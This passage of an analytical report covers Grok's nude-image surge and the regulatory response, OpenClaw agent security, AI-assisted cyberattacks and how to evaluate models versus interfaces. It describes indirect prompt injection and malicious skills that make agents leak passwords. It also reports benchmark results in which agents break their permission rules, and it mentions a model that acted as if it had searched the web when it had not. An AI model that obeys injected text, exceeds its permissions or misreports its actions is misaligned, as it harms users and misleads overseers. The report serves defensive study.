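| Grok refuses "remove her clothes" (May 2025) | Tagging Grok and getting public replies | Refusals at first, but similar requests worked by late December |
| Only paying users can make images on X (8–9 January) | Undressing people, for those who paid, and free use of Grok's website | Far fewer images on X |
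| Block on edits of real people in revealing clothing on X (14 January) | Sexual images in Grok's own app and website | Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made leotards and one-piece swimsuits |

The paywall is the better test of access. According to Harrison Dupré, X did not restrict what the feature could do, so paying users could still undress people in images. Conger and colleagues report that the number of these images still fell significantly. Engadget dismissed the change as turning the problem into a premium feature. That is fair, since X was still selling the ability to make the images, but Engadget overlooked how many people stopped when they had to pay.

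Besides raising the price, a paywall ties an account to a payment method, which may deter someone who expects the police to investigate. The number might have fallen anyway, since several governments had threatened X by then and users were tiring of the joke. Conger and colleagues give no figure for the fall, so it can't be compared with the rise.

According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, on 14 January X stopped Grok's account from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing, for all users in every country. X also said it would stop people from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis. A filter therefore blocked many of these requests on X without xAI withdrawing the image model.

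On 15 January, reporters from Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge found that Grok's standalone app and website were still generating photorealistic nude images of real people, including in the UK. If X and the app used the same image model, which xAI would have to confirm, this is close to a clean comparison of one model in two interfaces that differed mainly in the filter.

Wired had found before the block that the website was producing extremely graphic images for free, so the people crowding onto X for bikini pictures already had a more permissive option. Perhaps most of them didn't know about it, or they wanted an audience. The website may also have been just as busy as X. Nobody outside xAI can count the images that users make there in private, so we don't know how many people moved to the website after X's restrictions, and the fall in images on X may overstate the total fall.

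Restricting new images did little to remove existing ones. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible in posts on X. Engadget reported that even when X removed a post, the image often remained available at its own web address.

### Communities that tolerate more friction

Ease of use does not seem decisive, because online communities have been making such images with difficult tools since 2017. That year, Reddit users began putting celebrities' faces into pornography with software that took technical skill.

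*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask strangers to make these images. Over 41 days in early 2026, the study found 24,105 sexual images and videos of real people. Most came from models whose weights anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion, so no company could filter the requests. The people asking usually couldn't run the models themselves and had to wait for a volunteer. Volunteers answered only 22.6% of the 16,876 requests, though Cui and colleagues think the true rate is higher because their face-matching software missed some answers.

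Thousands of people will put up with a slow and unreliable process. About three quarters of the requests were for people who weren't celebrities, which suggests that many users wanted a picture of someone they knew. A paywall or a missing button is unlikely to stop someone who wants that.

However, the 4chan board produced about 590 items a day, while Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day by the Times's cautious estimate, more than 300 times as many. This comparison exaggerates the difference in harm, because the board's material was explicit and many of Grok's images showed people in swimwear. Even so, it fits the view that making a tool easier to use brings in many more casual users than the small number of people determined enough to use a difficult one.

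Ease of access seems to matter on 4chan too, where people evidently ask more when they think they will get an answer. Requests peaked when the most productive volunteer opened new threads, and the five busiest threads all belonged to regular volunteers.

A stronger objection is that shutting one outlet just moves people to another. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened after two events in spring 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent. A week later, MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed. The paper estimates how much activity three other sites would have had without these events, based on the sites' other pornographic sections.

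Activity rose. The deepfake section of one site had 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more new contributors, and 4chan's request board had about 3,300 more posts a week. But on the first site the increase began in March, before the law or the closure. AI image tools were also improving and spreading during 2025, which would have raised deepfake posts more than other pornography even without the law. The study is good evidence that the law and the closure didn't suppress the activity, but weaker evidence that they moved it elsewhere.

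These forums attract people who went looking for sexual deepfakes. Many of Grok's users were already on X and followed a trend, so they may have been less likely to look for another tool. The 4chan study can't show whether this is true, because it began 13 days after X's block and has no earlier figures for comparison.

Before Grok's surge, researchers had already found dedicated "nudify" websites that needed only a photo and a click, and some charged as little as six cents an image. Köver (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that some give the first few images away and ask only for an email address. Ease alone therefore doesn't explain why Grok produced so many of these images. Grok also had a huge audience already on X, and users could publish the result in the same thread.

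### What regulators targeted

Governments responded within days. On 2 January India gave X 72 hours to report on what it was doing, and French ministers referred the images to prosecutors. The UK's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X and xAI by 5 January. Malaysia and Indonesia then banned Grok, according to AFP, or X itself, according to Harrison Dupré. The Philippines banned Grok but lifted the ban on 21 January after xAI agreed to modify the tool for that market. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI.

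X put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Apple and Google, which had removed similar apps by other developers, kept Grok in their app stores.

The laws and investigations differ in what they regulate:

| Measure | Main target |
|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish the images, and platforms that don't remove them |
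| National bans in January 2026 | Access to Grok |
| European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act | How X assesses and reduces risks on its platform |
| UK offences covered by Home Office guidance in October 2026 | People who make or supply nudification tools |
| EU AI Act ban from 2 December 2026 | AI systems that make the images, and deliberate use of them |

None of these measures mainly targets the trained model, though the EU ban comes closest to treating model and interface together. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, added the ban to the AI Act, and Jarovsky (2026) quotes the text in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended for making such images, or if the system's training, capabilities or "user-facing functionalities" make them a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate.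 Businesses that deploy a system are covered only if they use it to make such images. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and for large companies the higher figure applies.

This wording suits the Grok case because a provider is responsible for the combination of button, filters and model, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove which was at fault. The safeguards could just as well be part of the interface. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples.

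But for adults the ban covers only images of "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activities, and it exempts edits that expose no more of either than the original did. A picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini probably falls outside it, so many of CCDH's three million images could be lawful under this rule, although X's own block in January covered them. The ban also covers foreseeable results only if they can be produced without significant technical modification, so it may not apply to developers whose open models produce these images only after someone else has retrained them. A nudify website built on such a model would still be covered, because making the images is its purpose.

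Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule, and argues that the Commission's investigation of Grok tests whether it can enforce the existing ones. Early enforcement of the new ban looks poor. The day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Newpost.gr's *Η ΕΕ απαγορεύει το ψηφιακό «γδύσιμο» ανθρώπων χωρίς συγκατάθεση* (2026) reports that the Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta for checks on nudification apps. Such checks could make the apps harder to find even if their operators ignore the law, but they wouldn't affect people who run open models on their own computers.

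## From chat window to agent: OpenClaw

X could restrict Grok for everyone at once because it controlled the product. No company can do that to OpenClaw, which is free software that people run on their own computers or rented servers. OpenClaw connects an existing AI model to a person's files, email and messaging accounts and lets the model act there. When it became popular in January 2026, people could plug in the same model they already used in a chat app, changing almost everything around the model but not the model itself.

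### What a harness adds to a model

In a chat app, the tenant with the broken boiler gets a draft letter and decides what to do with it. With an agent harness, the tenant can hand over the whole job of finding the lease, checking the earlier emails, writing to the landlord and following up next week. The model still only produces text, but the harness runs some of that text as commands and sends the results back to the model, which then writes the next command. This continues until the model writes that the job is done.

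To do this, the harness needs more than tools. It needs stored passwords to log in as the tenant and a memory to keep details about the boiler from one week to the next. It also has to show the model emails, web pages and files that other people wrote. A language model receives all of this in the same stretch of text as its instructions, and can mistake other people's text for instructions. A stranger's email might tell the agent to forward the tenant's bank statements, and the agent might do it. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. In a plain chat window, the same email might spoil a summary, but the app would have neither the bank statements nor a way to send them.

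A harness can ask the user to approve each step, which would catch many such errors but remove much of the convenience. MITRE (2026), a US nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, found that OpenClaw could delete files, use passwords and send data elsewhere without approval. OpenClaw also stored web pages, the user's commands and the output of add-ons in the same memory, without marking which to trust. An instruction planted in a web page could therefore affect the agent long after the user had closed the page.

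### OpenClaw's spread in January 2026

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) dates OpenClaw's release to November 2025. Users message it through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram and can choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Its Austrian developer, Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot, a pun on Claude. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and it had become OpenClaw by the end of that week.

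Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reports that the number of installations visible on the internet rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. A single new model can't easily explain this increase, because OpenClaw worked with several companies' models and had been available for two months. Models had probably become reliable enough at long tasks to make the software worth installing, but they were already that reliable in December.

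Censys, which scans the internet for connected machines, counted only installations whose control page, meant for the owner, was publicly reachable. It found these pages by searching for their title. Most of them still asked for a token, a kind of password, so outsiders could not necessarily use them. But MITRE describes a security researcher who had found hundreds of exposed control pages by 25 January and could read stored passwords for connected services and run commands.

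Later counts were very different:

| Source of the count | Installations | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 21,639 | Public control pages on 31 January |
| Bitsight | Over 30,000 | Everything seen from 27 January to 8 February |
| SecurityScorecard | Over 40,000 | Exposed installations, most running older versions |
| A live Censys search at a security conference | 230,000, then almost 500,000 a week later | Internet-facing installations |
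| CyberDesserts, using Censys | 63,070 | Machines that answered a probe on 31 March |

Some of the differences come from the period covered. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* gives Bitsight's total for 13 days, which would include an installation that someone tried for an afternoon and deleted. A one-day count would probably miss it. Censys searched for page titles containing the two older names, so it may have missed copies with a newer title. It also couldn't see copies whose owners used a protected connection.

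The two largest gaps are between figures from the same search engine. Claw Times (2026) reports the count of almost 500,000, which a security executive looked up during an interview. A broad search can include machines that have gone offline or count one machine several times. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) counted only machines that responded on the day of the count, and reports that exposure had fallen sharply since February. The rapid growth in late January is better established than any of the totals.

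Sources also disagree about who was to blame for the exposure. Censys says OpenClaw accepts connections only from the owner's computer by default, and that some owners chose to open it up. Techzine and Bitdefender say it accepts connections from any network by default. Perhaps they looked at different versions or installation methods. If the default was open, a different default setting could have protected thousands of people who never thought about it.

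### Malicious add-ons and official warnings

OpenClaw users can extend it with *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts written by other people. A malicious skill can steal passwords or change what the agent does later, because it runs with all of the agent's permissions. Security news from the SANS Internet Storm Center links to a report by the company Koi on 341 malicious skills. A later benchmark paper, *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), reports that more than 1,184 have been found in the official marketplace. This count may be higher than Koi's because attackers uploaded more skills or because researchers searched more thoroughly.

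Wang, Ba and colleagues also cite Cisco's finding that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability. Most of these vulnerabilities are presumably honest mistakes, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the skills are malicious.

In one demonstration, researchers published a poisoned skill that was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour, according to MITRE. They exploited flaws in the marketplace's API to make the skill look trustworthy, so the download count may not represent 4,000 people.

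Techzine reports that Belgium's Centre for Cybersecurity warned about critical vulnerabilities in OpenClaw and stressed how much access the agent needs. By 29 January the developers had fixed the flaws Techzine lists, but most of the installations SecurityScorecard found were running older versions. OpenClaw's owners each have to update their own copy, whereas OpenAI can fix ChatGPT for every user at once.

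None of these sources counts people who lost money or data. Security researchers, not criminals, carried out all four attacks that MITRE investigated. The malicious skills show that real attackers were trying, but not how often they succeeded.

### Changing the harness and keeping the model

Niu and colleagues tested five models in each of three harnesses: OpenClaw; NemoClaw, a version that separates some of its parts; and SeClaw, a version with many added defences. Their benchmark, SafeClawArena, has 406 tasks. In some, an honest user asks for something ordinary while an attacker interferes through a skill, the agent's memory or a document. In others, the agent might leak a password without being tricked. They ran the real harness software with simulated Google services and planted fake passwords in the files. A program then checked whether the passwords had leaked or the agent had followed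 the attacker's instructions.

| Attacks that succeeded (%) | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 67.2 | 68.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4 | 55.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 45.1 | 49.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 20.9 |

Someone running GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw could cut the success rate from 69.7% to 21.9% by switching to Claude Opus 4.6. Keeping GPT-5.4 and switching to SeClaw would have the same effect. Doing both would bring the rate down only to 20.9%, so in this case a safer model and a safer harness were substitutes for each other.

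For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the safer harness hardly changed the total and made some attacks more successful. Instructions hidden in documents worked 71% of the time in SeClaw, compared with 58% in OpenClaw. Niu and colleagues think this is because SeClaw makes the model fill in set fields when it sends a message, and Gemini filled them in with real passwords that it had previously left out. Claude's total also stayed steady, but in SeClaw malicious skills succeeded much less often (18%, down from 54%) while tampering with its memory and settings succeeded more often (32%, up from 10%).

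One type of attack succeeded every time in OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was running. It used a plugin, which is code that the harness runs without calling the model. It never succeeded in SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins that come with skills. This is clear evidence that some of the risk doesn't depend on the model. But SeClaw's users lose a feature, and Niu and colleagues acknowledge that part of its advantage comes from doing less.

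Most tasks start with the malicious material already in front of the agent, so these percentages measure how often attacks succeed. A real user's chance of being hacked also depends on how often anyone attacks, which the percentages leave out. The totals also reflect the mix of tasks the researchers chose.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within their permissions when nobody is attacking them. Their benchmark, HarnessAudit, has 210 ordinary tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare. Each task comes with rules about which tools and files the agent may use and what it may share. The researchers recorded every action, because an agent can give a good answer after reading files it wasn't allowed to open. They ran three models, each in both OpenClaw and its developer's own harness.

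| | Task milestones reached (0 to 1) | Respect for permissions (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Each of the three models got more done in its own developer's harness. The Claude models also broke fewer rules there, while GPT-5.4 broke more. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to GPT-5.4 taking many more actions in Codex, and found that violations rise with the number of actions.

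The choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness here. Among the seven models tested in OpenClaw, scores for respecting permissions ranged from 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while changing the harness moved a model's score by 0.09 to 0.19. But the study compared only two harnesses for each of three models, and a harness built for security might have moved the scores further.

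Claude Opus 4.6 was the most secure model in SafeClawArena and the worst at respecting permissions in HarnessAudit. The benchmarks measure different things, and a model can be good at spotting an attacker but still open files it shouldn't when working for an honest user. That probably doesn't fully explain the results, because HarnessAudit also included some hidden instructions, and every combination scored 0.24 or less out of 1 on those, with Claude in OpenClaw at 0.17. GPT-5.4 graded that part of the test, so the low scores may partly reflect a strict grader. Anyone choosing an agent from a single benchmark could easily pick the wrong one.

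Users can also have bad intentions. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, gave agents 205 harmful or suspicious instructions. The model Kimi K2.5 ran in both OpenClaw and KimiClaw, a service that the model's developer built on OpenClaw. Attempts to spread from one computer to others succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% in KimiClaw. The gap is large, but the percentages would fit one and eight successes out of 12, which is a tiny sample.

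KimiClaw did better on other instructions. Attempts to send stolen data out succeeded 20% of the time in OpenClaw and never in KimiClaw. KimiClaw's website blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms, which may have helped. The test counts some fairly harmless actions as successful attacks, such as looking up a computer's network settings, so its overall rates are a poor measure of how much damage an agent would do.

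*ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) compared OpenClaw with a harness adapted from Google's Gemini CLI, using 30 tasks based on crimes in US court records. When a malicious user persisted, none of the models ultimately refused in either harness. An AI judge rated the scale of harm that the agent's work could cause, from 0 to 100. The score rose from 60.7 in the Gemini CLI harness to 71.0 in OpenClaw for GLM-4.5, and from 57.7 to 70.7 for Qwen3-235B.

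This suggests that a harness can make an agent's help more dangerous without making the model more willing to help. But refusals were already at zero, so the comparison couldn't have shown an increase in willingness. The applications were simulations, and the judge assumed that someone would successfully deploy whatever the agent had built. A ten-point rise in such a rating may mean a more complete plan or just a more impressive-looking one. The paper gives GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-235B as examples of "several" models whose scores rose substantially, so they may not be typical of all six it tested in OpenClaw.

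### Whether a harness is still an interface

OpenClaw is an interface change if that term covers any change around a model that leaves its weights alone. It changed how people reached the model, how much effort a task took and where the output went. People who object to this description can point out that the system can do things that the model in a chat window could not. In ordinary speech, a program that can operate a computer is more capable than one that can only explain how to do it.

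A very patient person could get much the same work out of the model by copying each command out of a chat window, running it and pasting back the result. On a job with ten steps, the harness only saves that person some time. On a job with ten thousand steps, nobody would be that patient, so the harness makes the job practical for the first time. We therefore need to distinguish *model capability*, which depends on the weights, from *system capability*, which is what the model and the software around it can do together. OpenClaw raised system capability without changing model capability.

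That increase would have looked like a jump in capability to a developer that had tested the model only in a chat window. It would have been less surprising to a developer that had tested with tools, because the public would only have been catching up with its results. METR tests with good tools, so its results would already reflect much of the ability that OpenClaw brought out.

But even a thorough capability test would not measure an agent's permissions. An agent with the password to the tenant's email account is no better at reasoning than one without it, but it can do far more damage. Most of the problems reported in early 2026 involved permissions and exposure to outsiders: control pages on the public internet, stored passwords, and skills that could use everything the agent could use. A more capable model would have left those control pages exposed, but a harness that limited each skill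 to the files it needed would have reduced the damage without any change to the model.

A harness is still only as useful as the model inside it. The original GPT-3 would probably have gone wrong after a few steps in OpenClaw, and nobody would have trusted it with their email. People give agents more permissions partly because models have improved, so improvements in capability can lead to riskier interfaces.

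In HarnessAudit, moving a model from OpenClaw to its developer's harness changed task completion by only 0.04 to 0.10, so the move affected how safely the models worked more than how much they got done. Moving from a chat window to any harness would surely change system capability much more, but none of these studies includes a chat window for comparison.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

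Criminals can use harnesses too. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about what it calls agentic offensive frameworks in a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026). These are hacking harnesses that developers originally built to test an organisation's defences with its permission. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the rise mainly to the wide availability of these frameworks, together with cheap open models and illegal resellers of API access.

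Much of what the NCSC describes suggests that the added risk came from how existing tools were packaged together. The attackers exploited known kinds of weakness, and their agents used tools that a typical attacker could already get. The frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. The agency wrote both that the tools provide "no new capability" and that the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability". These statements are compatible if the first is about each tool and the second is about the whole system.

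In the formula for misuse, cheap automation mostly raises the number of attempts. It can also raise the share of targets eventually breached, since an agent can keep searching until it finds the one forgotten password. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen, which also suggests that the attacks had increased in number rather than sophistication.

Better models could still explain a good part of the rise. The frameworks need a model that can carry out a long series of steps without losing track of the task, and cheap open models had to become good enough for that. The low price may also reflect better models. If a company charges less for an existing model, only the friction has changed. But if a new, smaller model can do what only an expensive one could do before, better training has lowered the cost. Illegal resale is a clearer case of a new access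 route, because it gives people the same model without an account that the provider can trace and ban.

The question of how much each factor contributed may not have a single answer. The table uses invented figures for the number of organisations that attackers break into each month.

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without a framework | 10 | 15 |
| Attackers with a framework | 20 | 60 |

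The framework adds 10 break-ins a month with older models and 45 with newer ones. Switching from older to newer models adds 5 without the framework and 40 with it. Of the 50 extra break-ins in the rise from 10 to 60, 35 happen only when the framework and newer models are used together, and we could credit those 35 to whichever of the two arrived last. In reality, frameworks and models both improved during 2026, and nobody has published figures that would fill in the table.

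The size of the rise is also uncertain. Martin's report gives no number of incidents, and defenders can easily detect the frameworks, so AI-assisted attacks may be more likely to be noticed than other attacks. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, had reported that experts were not yet seeing exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities being found. The two reports may describe different things, since the attacks in the later one used familiar weaknesses. Reports from victims also take time to arrive.

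Data from Anthropic show people misusing models both with and without a harness. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, 67.3% of 832 accounts involved in misuse used AI to write malware, which needs only a chat window. Only 6.5% used it to help move through a network they had already broken into. But one state-sponsored group had turned Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, into an autonomous attack platform by connecting it to more tools. These data cover only Anthropic's models, so they would miss attackers who had moved to open ones.

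The models themselves may be starting to matter more relative to their packaging. A week after its post on frameworks, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. Packaging alone can't explain that result if earlier models failed the same test with equally good tools. It also can't explain a rise that began in September with cheap models and familiar weaknesses.

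Packaging and easy access seem to better explain why so many more people were attacking in the autumn, while improved models seem to better explain why the frameworks worked at all. Researchers could test this on a private network with known weaknesses by running the 2026 frameworks with open models from 2025 and 2026, then giving the same models to people with only a chat window. This would measure the chance of success for all four cells of the table. To learn about the number of attempts, they would still need incident counts from agencies such as the NCSC.

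## Whether evaluations should test interfaces as well as models

To avoid being surprised by something like OpenClaw, a developer could test every product built on its model, or test the model thoroughly enough that no later product would go beyond what the tests found. Researchers disagree about how much each kind of test can show, partly because they worry about different harms.

### The argument from context

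Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to look at a document. The danger is in the linked page, which the model is never shown, so a model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

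Disinformation poses the same problem. A propagandist can ask a model for an accurate summary of some news stories and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

These examples show that evaluators can't tell from an innocent-looking answer what someone will do with it. Testing the interface wouldn't necessarily help, because a chat app has no access to the page behind the link either. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences, such as email scanners and blocklists of dangerous web addresses, to be where the attack arrives. They also think a provider can judge an account with hundreds of requests much more easily than a single request. That is a reason to test the provider's monitoring, which is part of the system rather than the model, though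 they found little public evidence of how well it works.

Their argument is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they allow exceptions even there. AI-made child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so a model should always refuse to make it. They had also listed intimate images made without consent, but removed them because a model can't determine whether the person shown has agreed. A developer can still make its model refuse all nudity, which inconveniences users far less than refusing all emails.

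Later evidence gives less support to their argument about biological weapons. They wrote that the necessary information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were practical. The laboratory trial of novices fits that view, but novices with access to models have since done much better on written biology tests than those with the internet alone.

### The argument for testing the model

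In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and objected to blanket statements that exclude either. This position is hard to dispute, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions. It also concerns where to put safeguards, which is a separate question from where to test. For example, a company might find by testing its app that it flatters users too much, then fix the problem by retraining the model.

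A stronger argument for testing models is that interfaces change quickly. xAI altered Grok's instructions overnight, and a test of this week's app may be out of date before anyone publishes it. If a company releases a model's weights, or someone steals them, other people can build any interface and remove the filters. Only a test of the model at its most capable, with good tools and without refusals, can cover products that don't exist yet. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests that evaluators who want an upper bound on a capability may need to adjust their prompts over several runs to reduce refusals.

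This argument is convincing for rare and very severe misuse. If well-equipped experts can't get a working answer out of a model, a novice with a chat window almost certainly can't. But the bound depends on the testers' tools, and someone may build a better agent harness for the same weights next year. It also limits only the chance of success in the misuse formula, not the number of attempts. Grok could already undress people in photos in May 2025, so even a perfectly accurate capability test that month could have given no warning of the surge in December.

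A model's best performance is the wrong measure for accidental harm, because good elicitation produces the lowest error rate. In the Oxford medical trial, the models alone identified a relevant condition far more often than people using them did. A regulator who treated the models' score as a cautious estimate would have underestimated the risk. The network's guidance also covers typical performance, and evaluators who want to measure it are advised to make sure their results reflect how the model would perform in practice.

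### The same weights in different deployments

Safety engineers in older industries usually test the whole system in the setting where people will use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular road layouts and speed limits. Safety research on the most advanced AI models more often covers dangers that aren't specific to one application, such as a model explaining how to make a bomb.

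Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the case for testing systems as a formula:

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

The behaviour of a deployed product depends on the model's weights, the software around the model, and the context, including the users and any human oversight. Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The two products behave differently, but a test of the model alone would give the same result for both.

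The logic is sound, but it shows only that *S* and *C* can matter, and experiments are needed to measure how much. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small one that tested three models with four sets of instructions and produced 15 transcripts for each combination, 180 in all. Coders who didn't know which instructions a model had received rated from 0 to 2 how well it helped users check its replies. Instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every set of instructions.

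So a company can't test a system prompt on one model and assume that it will work on another. Testing interfaces alone is as much a problem as testing models alone. Similarly, in the harness benchmarks, SeClaw's defences helped GPT-5.4 a great deal but Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly at all.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined 16 benchmarks and found that none scored whether an answer helped the user verify it. Only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the model worked. The researchers took their criteria from research on how people use computers, and acknowledged that other criteria would reveal different gaps.

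The best objection they consider is that tests of the model alone are the only ones cheap and uniform enough to compare many companies' models. They suggest testing every model in the same few interfaces. That would make results comparable and show how sensitive each model is to changes in interface, but none of these interfaces would be identical to the product people use.

### Whether the tested model is the one people get

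Published test results are useful to the public only if the provider serves the model it tested. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosting companies). None gave enough information to connect a published safety evaluation to the system people were using. To make that connection, users would need a version number for the tested model, a matching number visible through the API, and a clear statement of which changes lead to a new evaluation.

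The paper also reports four small experiments, in which behaviour varied with the company hosting DeepSeek V3, with the language of the request and over 30 days. An unchanged model can answer differently in another language, so not all of this variation is evidence of hidden changes. But the documentation was too incomplete to identify the causes.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives more detail on what nine developers disclosed. Seven of the nine also had a chatbot to compare with the API.

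| Public information | Developers that provided it |
|---|---|
| Version numbers in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results with figures | 7 of 9 |
| The exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to check that the API serves the tested version | 0 of 9 |
| The exact version behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Anthropic was the only developer to name a tested version, and Abraham and Bucknall count even this as partial. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report that accompanied its release, used the names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers using the API could choose a dated version such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card didn't specify which version produced the results. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases.

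Both studies found that proof of a match was missing, but neither proved a mismatch, and the companies may well be serving what they tested. One hosting company, Replicate, already identifies each version by a fingerprint calculated from its contents, so outsiders can check that it hasn't changed. A chat app would need more than a fingerprint of the weights, because its system prompt, filters and routing can change separately.

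### How to evaluate a change of interface

Suppose a provider wants to add memory to its chat app. It should start by keeping the model version unchanged and the old app available on that version. If it has to release a new model at the same time, it should test both models in both apps.

Next, it should list everything that will differ for users, including the system prompt, search, filters, default settings and price. It should also list unchanged parts that depend on something that changed. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested safety filters that read a model's internal representation of a text. A very small shift in that representation cut the filters' accuracy score from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, and the filters made 72% of their mistakes with high confidence. The shift was artificial, so a real model update might do less damage,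 but a provider that changes the model shouldn't assume an untouched filter still works.

The provider can then send the same requests to both versions several times. Princeton researchers used five runs per task in the work behind their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). A single run can't show whether an agent that succeeds 70% of the time always fails on the same tasks, which a developer can work on, or fails on different tasks each time.

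*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of how much behaviour has changed between version *t* of a system and the next:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request and *g* is the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. *D* is the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes. If 6% of outcomes change between the old and new apps, but 5% change when the old app gets the same requests twice, switching to the new app probably had little effect. *D* also doesn't count cases where a bad answer replaces a good one, since both are answers, so the provider has to grade the content as well.

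An evaluation should also compare the grades request by request. Han, Jung and Lee warn in *SURE* that an update can improve the average safety score while bringing back failures that an earlier version had suppressed. Their procedure compares both versions on a fixed set of tests to decide whether to release the update, block it or refer it for further review.

Real conversations make better test material than invented ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had a new model write the next reply. Their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error was for a model that used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They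 predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live product. If the setup had matched the product exactly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. So even when a test is meant to evaluate a new model, its accuracy depends on reproducing the system around that model.

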